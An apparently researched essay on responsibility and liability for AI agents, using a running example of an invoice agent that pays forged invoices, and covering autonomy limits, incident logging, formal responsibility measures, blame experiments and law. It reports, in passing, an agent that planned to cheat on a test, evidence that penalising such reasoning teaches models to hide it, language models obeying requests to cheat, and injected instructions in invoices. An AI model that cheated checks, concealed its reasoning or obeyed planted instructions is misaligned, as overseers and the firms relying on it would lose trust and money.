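Under this proposal, agents would have legal duties but no rights. Giving an agent duties doesn't require anyone to think that it deserves blame or could pay damages. Weld and Etzioni's agent already had constraints that overrode its orders, and here the constraints would come from the law.

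The second step has some experimental support. In the die-roll study by Köbis and colleagues, language models obeyed requests to cheat far more often than people did. Those models are now old, and leading developers instruct their agents to follow the law, but a criminal would look for an agent that doesn't follow it.

O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic rules on injury to others. They would let an agent take some legal risks rather than obey every law perfectly. Agents need this flexibility, because one that refused whenever it doubted an instruction was legal would be useless. For example, if the owner tells the invoice agent to pay a supplier 30 days late, that might be a breach of contract, or an ordinary negotiating tactic that the supplier will tolerate. But if the owner tells it to backdate an invoice to deceive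 the tax office, it should refuse, and refusing wouldn't hurt an honest business.

Two problems remain. An agent relies on the information it has, so a dishonest owner may mislead it by saying that the backdated invoice is for a training exercise. An agent that follows the law will also follow bad laws. O'Keefe and colleagues appeal to the legitimacy of democratically enacted laws, which is a good reason to want such agents in a democracy but doesn't help people who live under a dictatorship.

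### Whether any agent should be fully autonomous

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose an outer limit for all agents. They sort agents by how much of a program's course the model controls. At the lowest level the model only produces text. Higher up, it chooses which tools to use and when to stop. At the top it writes new code and runs it. Their argument has four steps:

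1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risks to safety, privacy and security.
2. Below the top level, developers decide what code the agent can run, so they can block dangerous actions. A fully autonomous agent can write code that gets around those limits.
3. Agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks, and full autonomy has no clear benefit of its own.
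4. So nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "fully autonomous". At the top of their scale, Mitchell and colleagues place agents that write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents now write and run new code every day, but many can't go beyond such constraints. On the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, full autonomy means that the user can only watch or switch the agent off. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines a fully autonomous agent as one that performs *all* tasks without oversight, and notes that none is in operation.

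The best argument for giving agents great autonomy relies on limits outside the agent. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) argues for unrestricted coding agents inside a secured environment that protects passwords and other people's code. It concedes that this isn't yet feasible for general agents and may never be. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise says that a level 5 agent might be justified in a closed environment, or where human intervention makes the results worse. The invoice agent can't work in a closed environment, because its purpose is to send money out of the firm.

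Some researchers also defend full autonomy in the hope that it would help us understand human intelligence. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which they expect to be fully autonomous, could solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over a general intelligence.

They are right if full autonomy means that nobody can limit or stop the agent, since it is hard to think of a business that needs this. Their first step is weaker as advice on how often people should intervene. Human control reduces risk only if people use it well. A tester who approves 19 out of 20 dangerous commands is not doing so, and Moor's drivers, who caused accidents by overriding the computer, would increase the risk. A spending cap and an off switch keep people in control without requiring them to approve anything.

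*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) studies the rules of popular open-source software projects and finds that most allow contributors to use AI, but that fully autonomous agents are still largely forbidden. llama.cpp, a program for running language models, is one of the projects that restrict them. Volunteers have to read whatever an agent submits, so a careless agent makes work for people who never chose to use it. At least one project, however, has dropped its ban on AI-written contributions and added guidance for coding agents.

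Governments have done less that is specific to agents. Singapore released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, knew of no other formal framework for agents and found none from the European Union or the United States. According to the Singapore framework, there is no consensus on what an agent is. It instead lists common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over several steps towards a user's goal, and the invoice agent has these. The EU's AI Act does require human oversight of high-risk AI systems in general, and Baum and colleagues argue that limits set in advance can count towards that oversight.

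Moor would let a computer drive without a human override if that saved enough lives, but he would never let it choose people's basic values. Many decisions fall between the two and are harder to classify. A hospital's agent that decides which patients get a scarce drug is completing a task, but it is also deciding whose life matters more unless people have settled that beforehand. Even the invoice agent would be making a choice about values if it could decide how much of the suppliers' money the firm may risk.

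## Dividing responsibility after something has gone wrong

After a loss, people usually want to know whose fault it was before anyone has established what happened. When an agent is involved, the earliest explanation often comes from the agent, which may be wrong about itself, or from somebody with a reason to blame it. An inquiry will be fairer if it works in this order:

1. Reconstruct from the records who did what, and when.
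2. Find out which of those acts made a difference to the outcome.
3. Ask what each party knew or should have known, and what they could have done.
4. Decide who deserves blame, if anyone does.

Suppose the invoice firm reacts to its loss by asking the agent, the employee and a manager for their opinions on every large payment. Some months later, a second forged invoice for €40,000 arrives. All three approve it, and each can now blame the other two.

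### What the records have to show

The agent may have approved the invoice for any of several reasons. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt methods from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, and sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. If the developer's software cut off long documents before the model could read them, that would be a system factor. Hidden instructions in the invoice or a lack of access to past payments would be contextual factors. If the model received the right figures but misread them, that would be a cognitive error. Often several of these combine, and different people have to correct them.

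To tell the causes apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system (preferably with access to it), and information about its tools. Public databases of AI incidents seldom contain such things, because reporting is voluntary and the logs are sensitive. The firm has to keep its own records, and get the developer to keep the rest, before anything goes wrong. For each large payment, they should show:

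- what the agent received, including the invoice, its instructions and anything it retrieved from its notes
- what it decided, and where the information behind the decision came from
- which tools it used, what it sent to them and what came back
- which model, settings and permissions were in force
- when each person approved the payment, what their screen showed and whether they could have refused

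Many logs record only an agent's outputs, not its inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much harder this makes it to diagnose failures. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the component responsible for each failure and the step at which it became inevitable. Given complete records, language models identified the right component 66 per cent of the time and the right step 30 per cent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent.

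The inputs matter because a log entry recording a payment to a certain account looks the same whether the number came from the firm's supplier list or from a forger. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built artificial workflows with a similar fault, where a valid but wrong reference enters early and every later step relies on it. Given full records, five leading models found the step where the fault began in 34 to 97 per cent of cases. Zhu and Pu then cut the records down to the fields that fit two common monitoring standards. The models still detected almost every failure, but they found the origin in at most 0.5 per cent of cases. When the records left out only the content of the decision, no model found the origin.

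Natural failures are much harder to trace than ones that researchers plant. The method reported in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) located 91 per cent of planted errors but only 27 per cent of the natural failures in Chen and colleagues' collection. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 1,140 longer runs that had failed, in which the decisive mistake came a median of 48 steps before the end. Their best method found the exact step 24 per cent of the time and the responsible role about half the time.

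A firm shouldn't let a program name the culprit. Sometimes nobody can tell where a failure began, because two different origins would have left identical records. Zhu and Pu created such pairs, for which the only correct answer was that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Even with a prompt designed to discourage unsupported answers, two of the five models named a single origin every time. Human investigators are also under pressure to produce a name, and they should be free to write "not established" in a report.

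Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning plainly showed a plan to cheat on a test by skipping parts of it. But they also cite evidence that developers who penalise a model for such reasoning may teach it to hide what it is doing. Investigators can therefore use the reasoning as a lead, but they need to check it.

Records of the agent alone aren't enough to divide responsibility. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which deals with reporting security incidents, points out that an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a genuine, authenticated user. Investigators also have to know who gave each instruction and with what authority.

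Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to a later checker if that checker was supposed to catch the earlier mistake and didn't. This convention is reasonable for engineers deciding which component to repair, but it would be harmful outside this research. It would make the manager at the invoice firm a moral crumple zone, because the whole failure would fall on the manager, who came last, even if the firm had given them no time to check.

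### Which acts made a difference

The simplest test of whether an act mattered is whether the outcome would have been different without it. This works for the first forged invoice, which the agent couldn't have paid without the employee's approval. It fails for the second if the firm required only two approvals out of three and all three were given. The payment would still have gone out if any one of the approvers had refused, so each can truthfully say that their own approval changed nothing, even though the approvals together allowed the payment.

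In 2004 the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that deals with this. They ask how many other things would have had to be different before a party's act decided the outcome. If the act was a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of such changes. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0. Their example is an election with 11 voters. When a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each has a degree of 1/6.

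The same calculation for the three approvals gives a different answer for each rule the firm might have chosen.

| Approvals required | Other refusals needed before one approval is decisive (k) | Degree of each party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two of three | 1 | 1/2 | 1½ |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 3 |

These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of a whole. If the firm treated them as shares of the €40,000, it would collect €60,000 from the three parties under the two-of-three rule and €120,000 if it had required all three approvals. Under the one-of-three rule they do add up to 1, so someone who had worked out only that case could easily mistake them for shares.

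A high degree isn't a sign of bad behaviour or of a bad arrangement. When all three approvals are required, each party has the highest possible degree because any of them could have stopped the payment alone. A party's degree can also change because of what somebody else did. If the manager had refused under the two-of-three rule, the manager's degree would be 0, but the agent's and the employee's would each rise from 1/2 to 1, even though neither had acted differently.

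The agent gets the same number as the manager, but that number doesn't show whether the agent deserves blame. If the firm had replaced the agent with a coin, and the coin had come up "approve", the coin's degree of responsibility would also be 1/2. Chockler and Halpern also use their measure to check software, where it assigns degrees of responsibility to states of a program. They deliberately leave out intentions and alternative courses of action, although both matter morally, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

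The measure ignores some differences that people care about. The only voter in a 1–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1, and so does each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election, although those 100 may feel less responsible for the result. Chockler and Halpern allow some acts to carry more weight than others, but then somebody has to justify the weights.

The degrees also depend on details, such as times, that only a good record can supply. Suppose the firm's software sent the money as soon as the second approval arrived, and the manager approved a minute later. The manager's approval then did not cause the payment, so the manager's degree is 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. Billy's degree is 0, and Suzy's is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model includes the possibility that Billy,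 whose aim is perfect, would have missed. The agent and the employee, whose approvals came first, are in Suzy's position.

### What each party believed

Chockler and Halpern use a second measure, the degree of blame, to account for what a party knew. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the party considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the party thought each one was. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets, the rest hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. After they fire, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

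The degree of blame can depend on whether a party is judged by what they believed or by what they should have believed. For example, suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what they believed, but high given what they would have believed had they read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure.

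The employee at the invoice firm resembles this doctor. Suppose the firm requires two approvals out of three, and the employee expects the other two parties to approve. An employee who hasn't read the invoice might assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is forged, which gives a degree of blame of 0.001 × 1/2, or 0.0005. If anyone who read the invoice would have put that chance at 60 per cent, the degree of blame by that standard is 0.6 × 1/2, or 0.3. The second figure is 600 times the first, entirely because the employee didn't read the invoice.

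Blame also depends on what people believe about each other, which can have perverse results. Suppose the firm requires all three approvals and the employee is certain that the manager will stop any forgery. The employee then believes that approving a forged invoice could never lead to a loss, so the degree of blame is 0. But people who are sure that somebody else will catch a mistake tend to stop reading what they approve. Investigators therefore have to ask whether the employee had good reason to be so confident, which would not be the case if the manager was known to approve everything.

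The two-of-three rule removes this excuse. If the manager refuses, approval from the agent and the employee is still enough to send the money, so the employee's decision determines whether it is sent. An employee who relied on the manager to stop the payment has misunderstood the rule.

An investigator could also calculate a degree of blame for the agent from the probabilities it assigned or should have assigned. An agent that had no access to past payments might have a low degree of blame. But even a high degree wouldn't make the agent blameworthy, just as it wouldn't make a coin blameworthy.

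Chockler and Halpern's measures are also not enough to judge the humans, because they don't take account of whether an employee had 18 seconds or six minutes to decide, or whether the last person to refuse a payment got into trouble for it. An inquiry has to establish these things separately before it blames anyone.

### Tracing responsibility forwards and backwards

Counting changes treats the three approvals alike, whatever order they came in. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, think the order matters. They hold a party responsible for an outcome if it could have acted in a way that guaranteed prevention, whatever the others did afterwards. If no party could have done so, a party has second-order responsibility if it could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible. In their example, nobody reviews a conference paper. The reviewer is responsible if the chair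 assigned the paper to one, but if the chair never assigned it, the chair has second-order responsibility.

Suppose the agent decides first, then the employee, then the manager, each knowing what the others have decided so far, and the firm counts the approvals at the end. With two approvals required, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The manager is not responsible. Two approvals were already in, so a refusal would have changed nothing.
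2. The employee could have refused, but the manager might then have supplied the second approval. The agent was in a similar position, because the two people after it could both have approved. Neither could guarantee prevention, so nobody is responsible in the ordinary sense.
3. If the employee had refused, the manager would have had the deciding vote and would have been responsible for any payment. The employee could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible, and didn't, so the employee has second-order responsibility.
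4. The agent has it too. If the agent had refused, the employee could have blocked the payment for certain.

Jiang and Naumov prove that when each of n parties acts once, in turn, and the outcome is one they should have avoided, at least one of them is always responsible at order n or lower. They prefer this to holding a group responsible, because the members of a group can blame one another in a circle. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the responsible party is a person. If a single approval were enough to send the money, and all three parties approved, only the agent would be responsible under their definition, because it approved first and nobody after it could undo that. A firm that wants a human being to answer for every payment could instead require all three approvals. Everyone who approved would then have had the power to prevent the payment, and would be responsible in the ordinary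 sense.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) instead starts with the recipient. It uses promise theory, which models a system as independent parties that can each make promises only about their own behaviour. Whatever one party sends another is therefore only an offer. Under Burgess's Downstream Principle, causal responsibility lies with the party that accepts the offer and acts on it, much as a person thrown a ball decides whether to catch it.

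For a forged invoice, the chain would run roughly as follows. The agent's software accepts the invoice and passes it to the language model, which accepts the request and recommends payment. The software accepts the recommendation, although it could have rejected it, and so do the people who approve the payment. Burgess assigns "ultimate responsibility" for the agent to its owner, and final responsibility for using the whole chain to the end user. At a small firm, the owner and the end user are likely to be the same people.

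The three accounts disagree most about the manager, as the table shows for a firm that requires two approvals.

| Party, in order | Degree of responsibility | Higher-order account | Promise theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1/2 | Second-order responsibility | Responsible for accepting the invoice and the model's advice, with its owner ultimately responsible |
| Employee | 1/2 | Second-order responsibility | Responsible for accepting the agent's recommendation |
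| Manager | 1/2 | None | Responsible for accepting what the other two passed on, as the last person to choose |

Jiang and Naumov are right about whether the manager could have prevented this payment, but a manager who approved it without looking still neglected a duty, and was lucky that it made no difference this time. None of the three accounts covers this failure, because they all concern causes and choices.

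Promise theory is useful for asking what each person accepted and whether they could have refused it, which quickly exposes anyone who trusted the agent because it was convenient. But as a rule for assigning responsibility, it puts too much on the last person in the chain. A junior employee who gets into trouble for every refusal can hardly be said to have accepted the agent's advice. Under this rule, the forger at the start of the chain merely made an offer, although there would have been no loss without it, and Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the forger a degree of responsibility of 1. Burgess concedes that a chain of many agents may have no single logical end, and that proof of a negligent policy could shift the balance of blame.

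### How people divide blame

Experiments suggest that ordinary people's judgments follow none of these accounts. Researchers usually describe an accident to volunteers online and ask them to rate everyone involved.

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) told participants about a driver whose warning system was either working or off. In the main study, with 746 participants, the system used AI. When the car crashed, participants rated the AI system 47 points more responsible if it was working than if it was off, and the driver 28 points less responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the AI. A follow-up with 194 participants used the same stories without AI and found no reliable change in ratings of the driver or the device. Yet participants in both studies described the system as a tool. The follow-up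 was much smaller and may have missed a modest effect, but the label "AI" seems to affect how people assign responsibility.

Participants also gave credit more readily than blame. They rated a working AI system 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the driver didn't, although the system gave the same warning in both cases. The driver's rating hardly depended on the outcome.

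When a person and a machine share control and both make mistakes, people may blame the machine less. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) told participants about cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, either of which could be human or machine. In each story the car killed a pedestrian. If only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that one far more, whether it was human or machine. If both had, they rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a scale from 0 to 100, in one study with 786 participants and another with 382. The machine's rating was 68 when both drivers were machines, but for the same behaviour it was 57 as main driver and 53 as second driver when the other driver was human. The gap between human and machine was smaller in three further studies,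 and under three points in the largest, which had 2,000 participants.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash. There doesn't seem to be a general bias for or against machines, and whom people blame depends largely on the comparison that the story invites.

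Agents also raise the question of who chose the goal and who chose the method. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told people about an AI system that hacked bank accounts and varied how much of this the user had asked for. Each version had 50 to 60 participants, who rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

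| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Make money, by a method the AI chose | 50 | 74 |
| Neither, since the AI chose the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

It is reasonable to blame a user less when their request was innocent. But in the die-roll study by Köbis and colleagues, vague instructions made it easier to ask for cheating, and they may also make it easier to escape blame afterwards.

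In another study with 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the user's blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was described as a single system, even though the user had done the same thing in both versions. Adding a developer who had failed to run safety tests also lowered blame ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. Participants could have given everyone 100, so they did not have to blame one party less in order to blame another more.

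Mock jurors, by contrast, must make their figures add up to 100 per cent. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans two of four stories each about harm involving generative AI, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. About 36 per cent of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. Nguyen and colleagues then explained to everyone that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI.

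Three participants each began by giving the victim 10 per cent of the blame, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. When the AI could no longer take any blame, one moved its whole 15 to the deployer. Another raised everyone else's share roughly in proportion. The third ended with 25 for the victim, 30 for the deployer and 45 for the user, which left the deployer with less blame than before. In 73 per cent of the judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user. If we allow for people who simply scaled everyone up, the figure is 27 per cent, which is still a sizeable minority.

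### Which of these should guide an inquiry

The formal measure is a better guide than ordinary judgment to who made a difference. If the user's request and the AI's hacking were both necessary for the theft, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, even if somebody describes the AI as two components or mentions its developer. Ordinary judgments change with such descriptions, so a company may make its own part look smaller, without changing any facts, by listing the model, the software around it and the payment tool as separate parties in its incident report.

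People's ordinary judgments better reflect what the measure omits. Carro and Lagnado's participants distinguished a user who asked for a crime from one who didn't, although both requests may have been equally necessary to the theft. People can also be fairly systematic if they first answer specific questions. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. Among parties judged to have caused the harm unintentionally, those with more of the duty and the ability received at least as much fault as those with less in 84 per cent of comparisons, whereas assigning shares at random would have produced this result in 58 per cent. The exact percentages were much less dependable. When participants' answers about two parties were identical, the parties' shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37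 per cent of the time. An inquiry can use these questions to rank the people involved, but it should be wary of putting a percentage on anyone's blame.

Its result also depends on whose decisions are included. An inquiry into the second forged invoice that looked only at the three approvals would miss the owner's decision not to give the agent access to past payments. Suppose the agent would have refused the invoice if it had been able to see those payments. Because two approvals were required, one of the other two approvers would also have had to refuse to stop the payment. The owner's decision therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, the same as each approval. If the records also show that the employee had 18 seconds and that the manager's screen showed only "approved by two others", the owner probably deserves more blame than either of them.

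## Who pays: legal liability for what an agent does

The forger owes the firm €40,000, but the firm is unlikely to find the forger, so somebody else has to bear the loss. That may not be the person most to blame. The employee who approved the first forged invoice without reading it was careless, but many countries limit what an employer can recover from an employee for ordinary carelessness, and few employees could pay €40,000 anyway. The firm will probably absorb most of the loss, even if the owner did nothing wrong.

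That isn't necessarily unjust, because courts make people pay to compensate those who have lost something, and not only to punish. When a bakery's driver dents a parked car, the bakery pays for the repair, and nobody concludes that the baker is a bad person. A court can therefore decide who pays for an agent's mistake without deciding whether the agent is a moral agent, or whether anybody deserves blame. This is just as well, since suppliers want their money within 30 days. (Criminal punishment is harder to impose in this way, because it usually requires a guilty state of mind.)

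### Contracts

If the forger copied a genuine bill, the firm still owes the real supplier €40,000, because paying a stranger doesn't settle a debt. It makes no difference that the agent fell for the forgery. The firm may recover a little from the agent's developer under their contract, but software companies commonly cap their liability. If the firm pays €200 a month and the cap is a year's fees, it can recover at most €2,400. The bank will usually owe nothing, because it carried out an instruction that came with valid credentials.

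Agents also make contracts. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. Under such a rule, if the invoice agent accepts a supplier's offer of faster delivery for an extra €300, the firm owes the €300. Courts decide what a party intended by asking what a reasonable person would have understood from its words and conduct. This test suits software quite well because nobody has to look for an intention inside the program.

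Contract law works less well when a buying agent makes an absurd mistake. If the agent orders 10,000 boxes of paper for a firm of twelve people, a human seller will probably phone to check, and a court may refuse to enforce the order if the seller knew it was a mistake. A selling agent might accept the order within a second. The court then has to decide what the seller should have built its agent to notice, which is closer to a question about negligence than about contracts.

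### Agency law

The law of agency is much older than software agents. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, describes a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on their behalf and under their control. The principal is bound by what the agent does within its authority. The principal may also be bound by an unauthorised act if an outsider reasonably believed, from what the principal had said or done, that the agent had authority.

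Suppose the firm limits its software agent to €5,000, and the agent promises a supplier €9,000. If the firm had honoured similar promises before and the supplier couldn't have known about the limit, a court applying these rules would probably make the firm pay. If the supplier had read the limit in the agent's signed grant, it couldn't reasonably have believed the agent was authorised to promise €9,000. So the credentials that provide thin identification would also help settle disputes about authority.

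However, the Restatement's agent is a person who consents to the job, owes the principal loyalty, and may have to compensate the principal for disobeying instructions. The invoice agent can't consent or compensate anyone, and it is loyal only as far as somebody has built it to be. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, therefore advise against applying agency law directly to software. They also worry that doing so helps people who want to argue that software is becoming conscious.

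Desai and Riedl propose treating agency law as a list of harms and using engineering to prevent them. Much of this relies on APIs, the fixed sets of requests that one program will accept from another. If the bank's API has no request for taking out a loan, the agent can't use it to borrow money, whatever its reasoning. They also find that computer scientists who work on aligning AI with human values have neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest. This would matter to the invoice firm if its agent recommended a lender that paid the developer a commission.

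This is good advice for building agents, but somebody still has to pay when the engineering fails. One of Desai and Riedl's examples suggests that it should be the company using the software. A businessman used AI tools to run most of his company, including customer service, and when the software quoted the wrong prices, he honoured them. A court can require a less scrupulous owner to do the same by treating what the software did as the company's own act, without calling the software an agent in the legal sense.

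### Negligence without a careless mind

Suppose the invoice agent, while checking for forgers, emails the firm's business contacts to warn them about an honest supplier, and the supplier loses a €15,000 order. If liability depended on whether somebody knew the warning was false, the supplier might get nothing, because nobody at the firm knew about the warning and the agent may not know things in the required sense.

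Ayres and Balkin want to prevent this kind of escape:

1. When courts make liability depend on what someone actually knew or intended, the best reason is to protect human freedom. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, because otherwise people might be afraid to join in public debate.
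2. Present AI programs have no freedom to protect, and they can't be afraid to speak.
3. Courts already have standards that don't depend on anyone's real state of mind. They ask whether people took reasonable care, and they sometimes presume that people intended the obvious results of what they did.
4. So courts should judge AI programs by such objective standards, and make the people who design and use the programs answer for them.

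The second step doesn't fully follow, because the people behind a program can still fear liability. A developer who might have to pay for every false statement could make its model refuse to discuss real people, including politicians who deserve scrutiny. A standard of reasonable care reduces this worry, since the developer would not have to pay for mistakes that no sensible precaution would have prevented.

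The larger difficulty is deciding whose care the court should judge. When an employee is careless at work, the employer usually has to pay, even if it chose and trained the employee carefully. Ayres and Balkin compare people who use AI to such employers, but they also say liability depends on whether those people acted reasonably. Suppose the owner had tested the agent for months before it sent the false warning. The supplier would bear the loss if the court asked whether the owner took reasonable care, but the firm would have to pay the €15,000 if the court asked whether a reasonable bookkeeper would have sent the warning.

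The first question is better. Otherwise the firm would owe suppliers less care than before just because it had replaced a bookkeeper with software, and Ayres and Balkin themselves insist that people shouldn't be able to reduce their duty of care this way. The firm also chose the agent and saves the bookkeeper's wages, while the supplier gets nothing from the arrangement.

A negligence claim is less useful to the firm when the firm itself has lost the money. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for financial loss without injury or damage to property, unless the case falls within a recognised exception. Even if a court found the developer a quarter to blame for the forged invoice, and so liable for €10,000, the cap in the contract might reduce this to €2,400.

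### Defective products

An injured person can sometimes claim from the manufacturer instead. American law recognises defects in manufacturing, in design, and in instructions or warnings. Manufacturing defects are rare in software, because all the copies are normally the same. Design defects matter more, and a warning label would not excuse a careless design. Ayres and Balkin think a language model that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person should be treated as a case of defective design. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it doesn't research a topic the way a journalist should.

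Courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against the cost of making it safer. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same invoice agent, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing €40,000 to a forger. Their expected losses total €400,000 a year. A check that compares bank details with earlier invoices and prevents 80 per cent of these losses would save €320,000 a year. If the check costs the developer €50,000 a year to run, an agent without it looks defective. If only 100 firms used the agent, the check would save €32,000 a year, and the developer could reasonably leave it out.

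This calculation partly answers the old objection that designers can't foresee what an agent will do. The developer only has to foresee that forgers exist and roughly how often they succeed, not any particular forged invoice. The calculation is less helpful when an agent misreads one invoice in 1,000 for reasons nobody understands. That agent may make fewer mistakes than any bookkeeper, and it is hard to call a product defective if nobody knows how to make a better one.

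This route is about to become easier in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It holds manufacturers liable regardless of fault, and Inside Privacy lists AI and other software among the products it newly covers. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, the directive also gives claimants more access to evidence and allows presumptions that make their case easier to prove. Member states must bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market from that date.

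The invoice agent is already in use, so the old rules still apply to it. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. If the developer puts a new model into the agent in January, the developer's liability could change immediately, perhaps without either party noticing.

The invoice firm will still not be able to recover the €40,000 under the directive, which compensates people, not companies. It covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss. Someone whose agent deletes their family photographs may have a claim, while the firm has to rely on its contract and national law. The European Commission had also proposed a directive on AI liability to make it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused harm. Law360 reports that the Commission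 withdrew it on 11 February 2025.

### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduction after the trip. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot also linked to a page that contradicted this. He flew to his grandmother's funeral, and Air Canada refused him the reduction.

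In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It found that the airline owed him a duty of care and had negligently given him inaccurate information through its chatbot, and that he lost money by relying on it. His loss was purely financial, which courts usually don't compensate in negligence cases, but negligent misrepresentation is one of the exceptions.

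Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, told people. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument was weak because even if the chatbot had been an employee, the airline would normally have been liable for its mistakes.

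Sookman (2024) considers *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision also carries little weight as a precedent, since the tribunal handles claims of up to $5,000. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Even so, few companies would want to argue in court that a customer shouldn't have believed their website.

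### Who enters the website

A much larger case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents weren't welcome, but Perplexity declined to have Comet send a label with its requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

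Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and under a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order keeping the Assistant out of Amazon's shop. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted it. The hacking law applies to people who intentionally "access" a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) and Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describe how the Assistant works:

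1. The user asks it to find something on Amazon.
2. Comet, running on the user's own computer, requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, which the Assistant carries out in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. The judges relied on *Van Buren*, an earlier Supreme Court decision in which "access" meant entering a computer system. They ruled out the Assistant because it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That left the user and Perplexity, since the statute counts companies as persons. The judges held that the user entered Amazon's system, with the Assistant's help.

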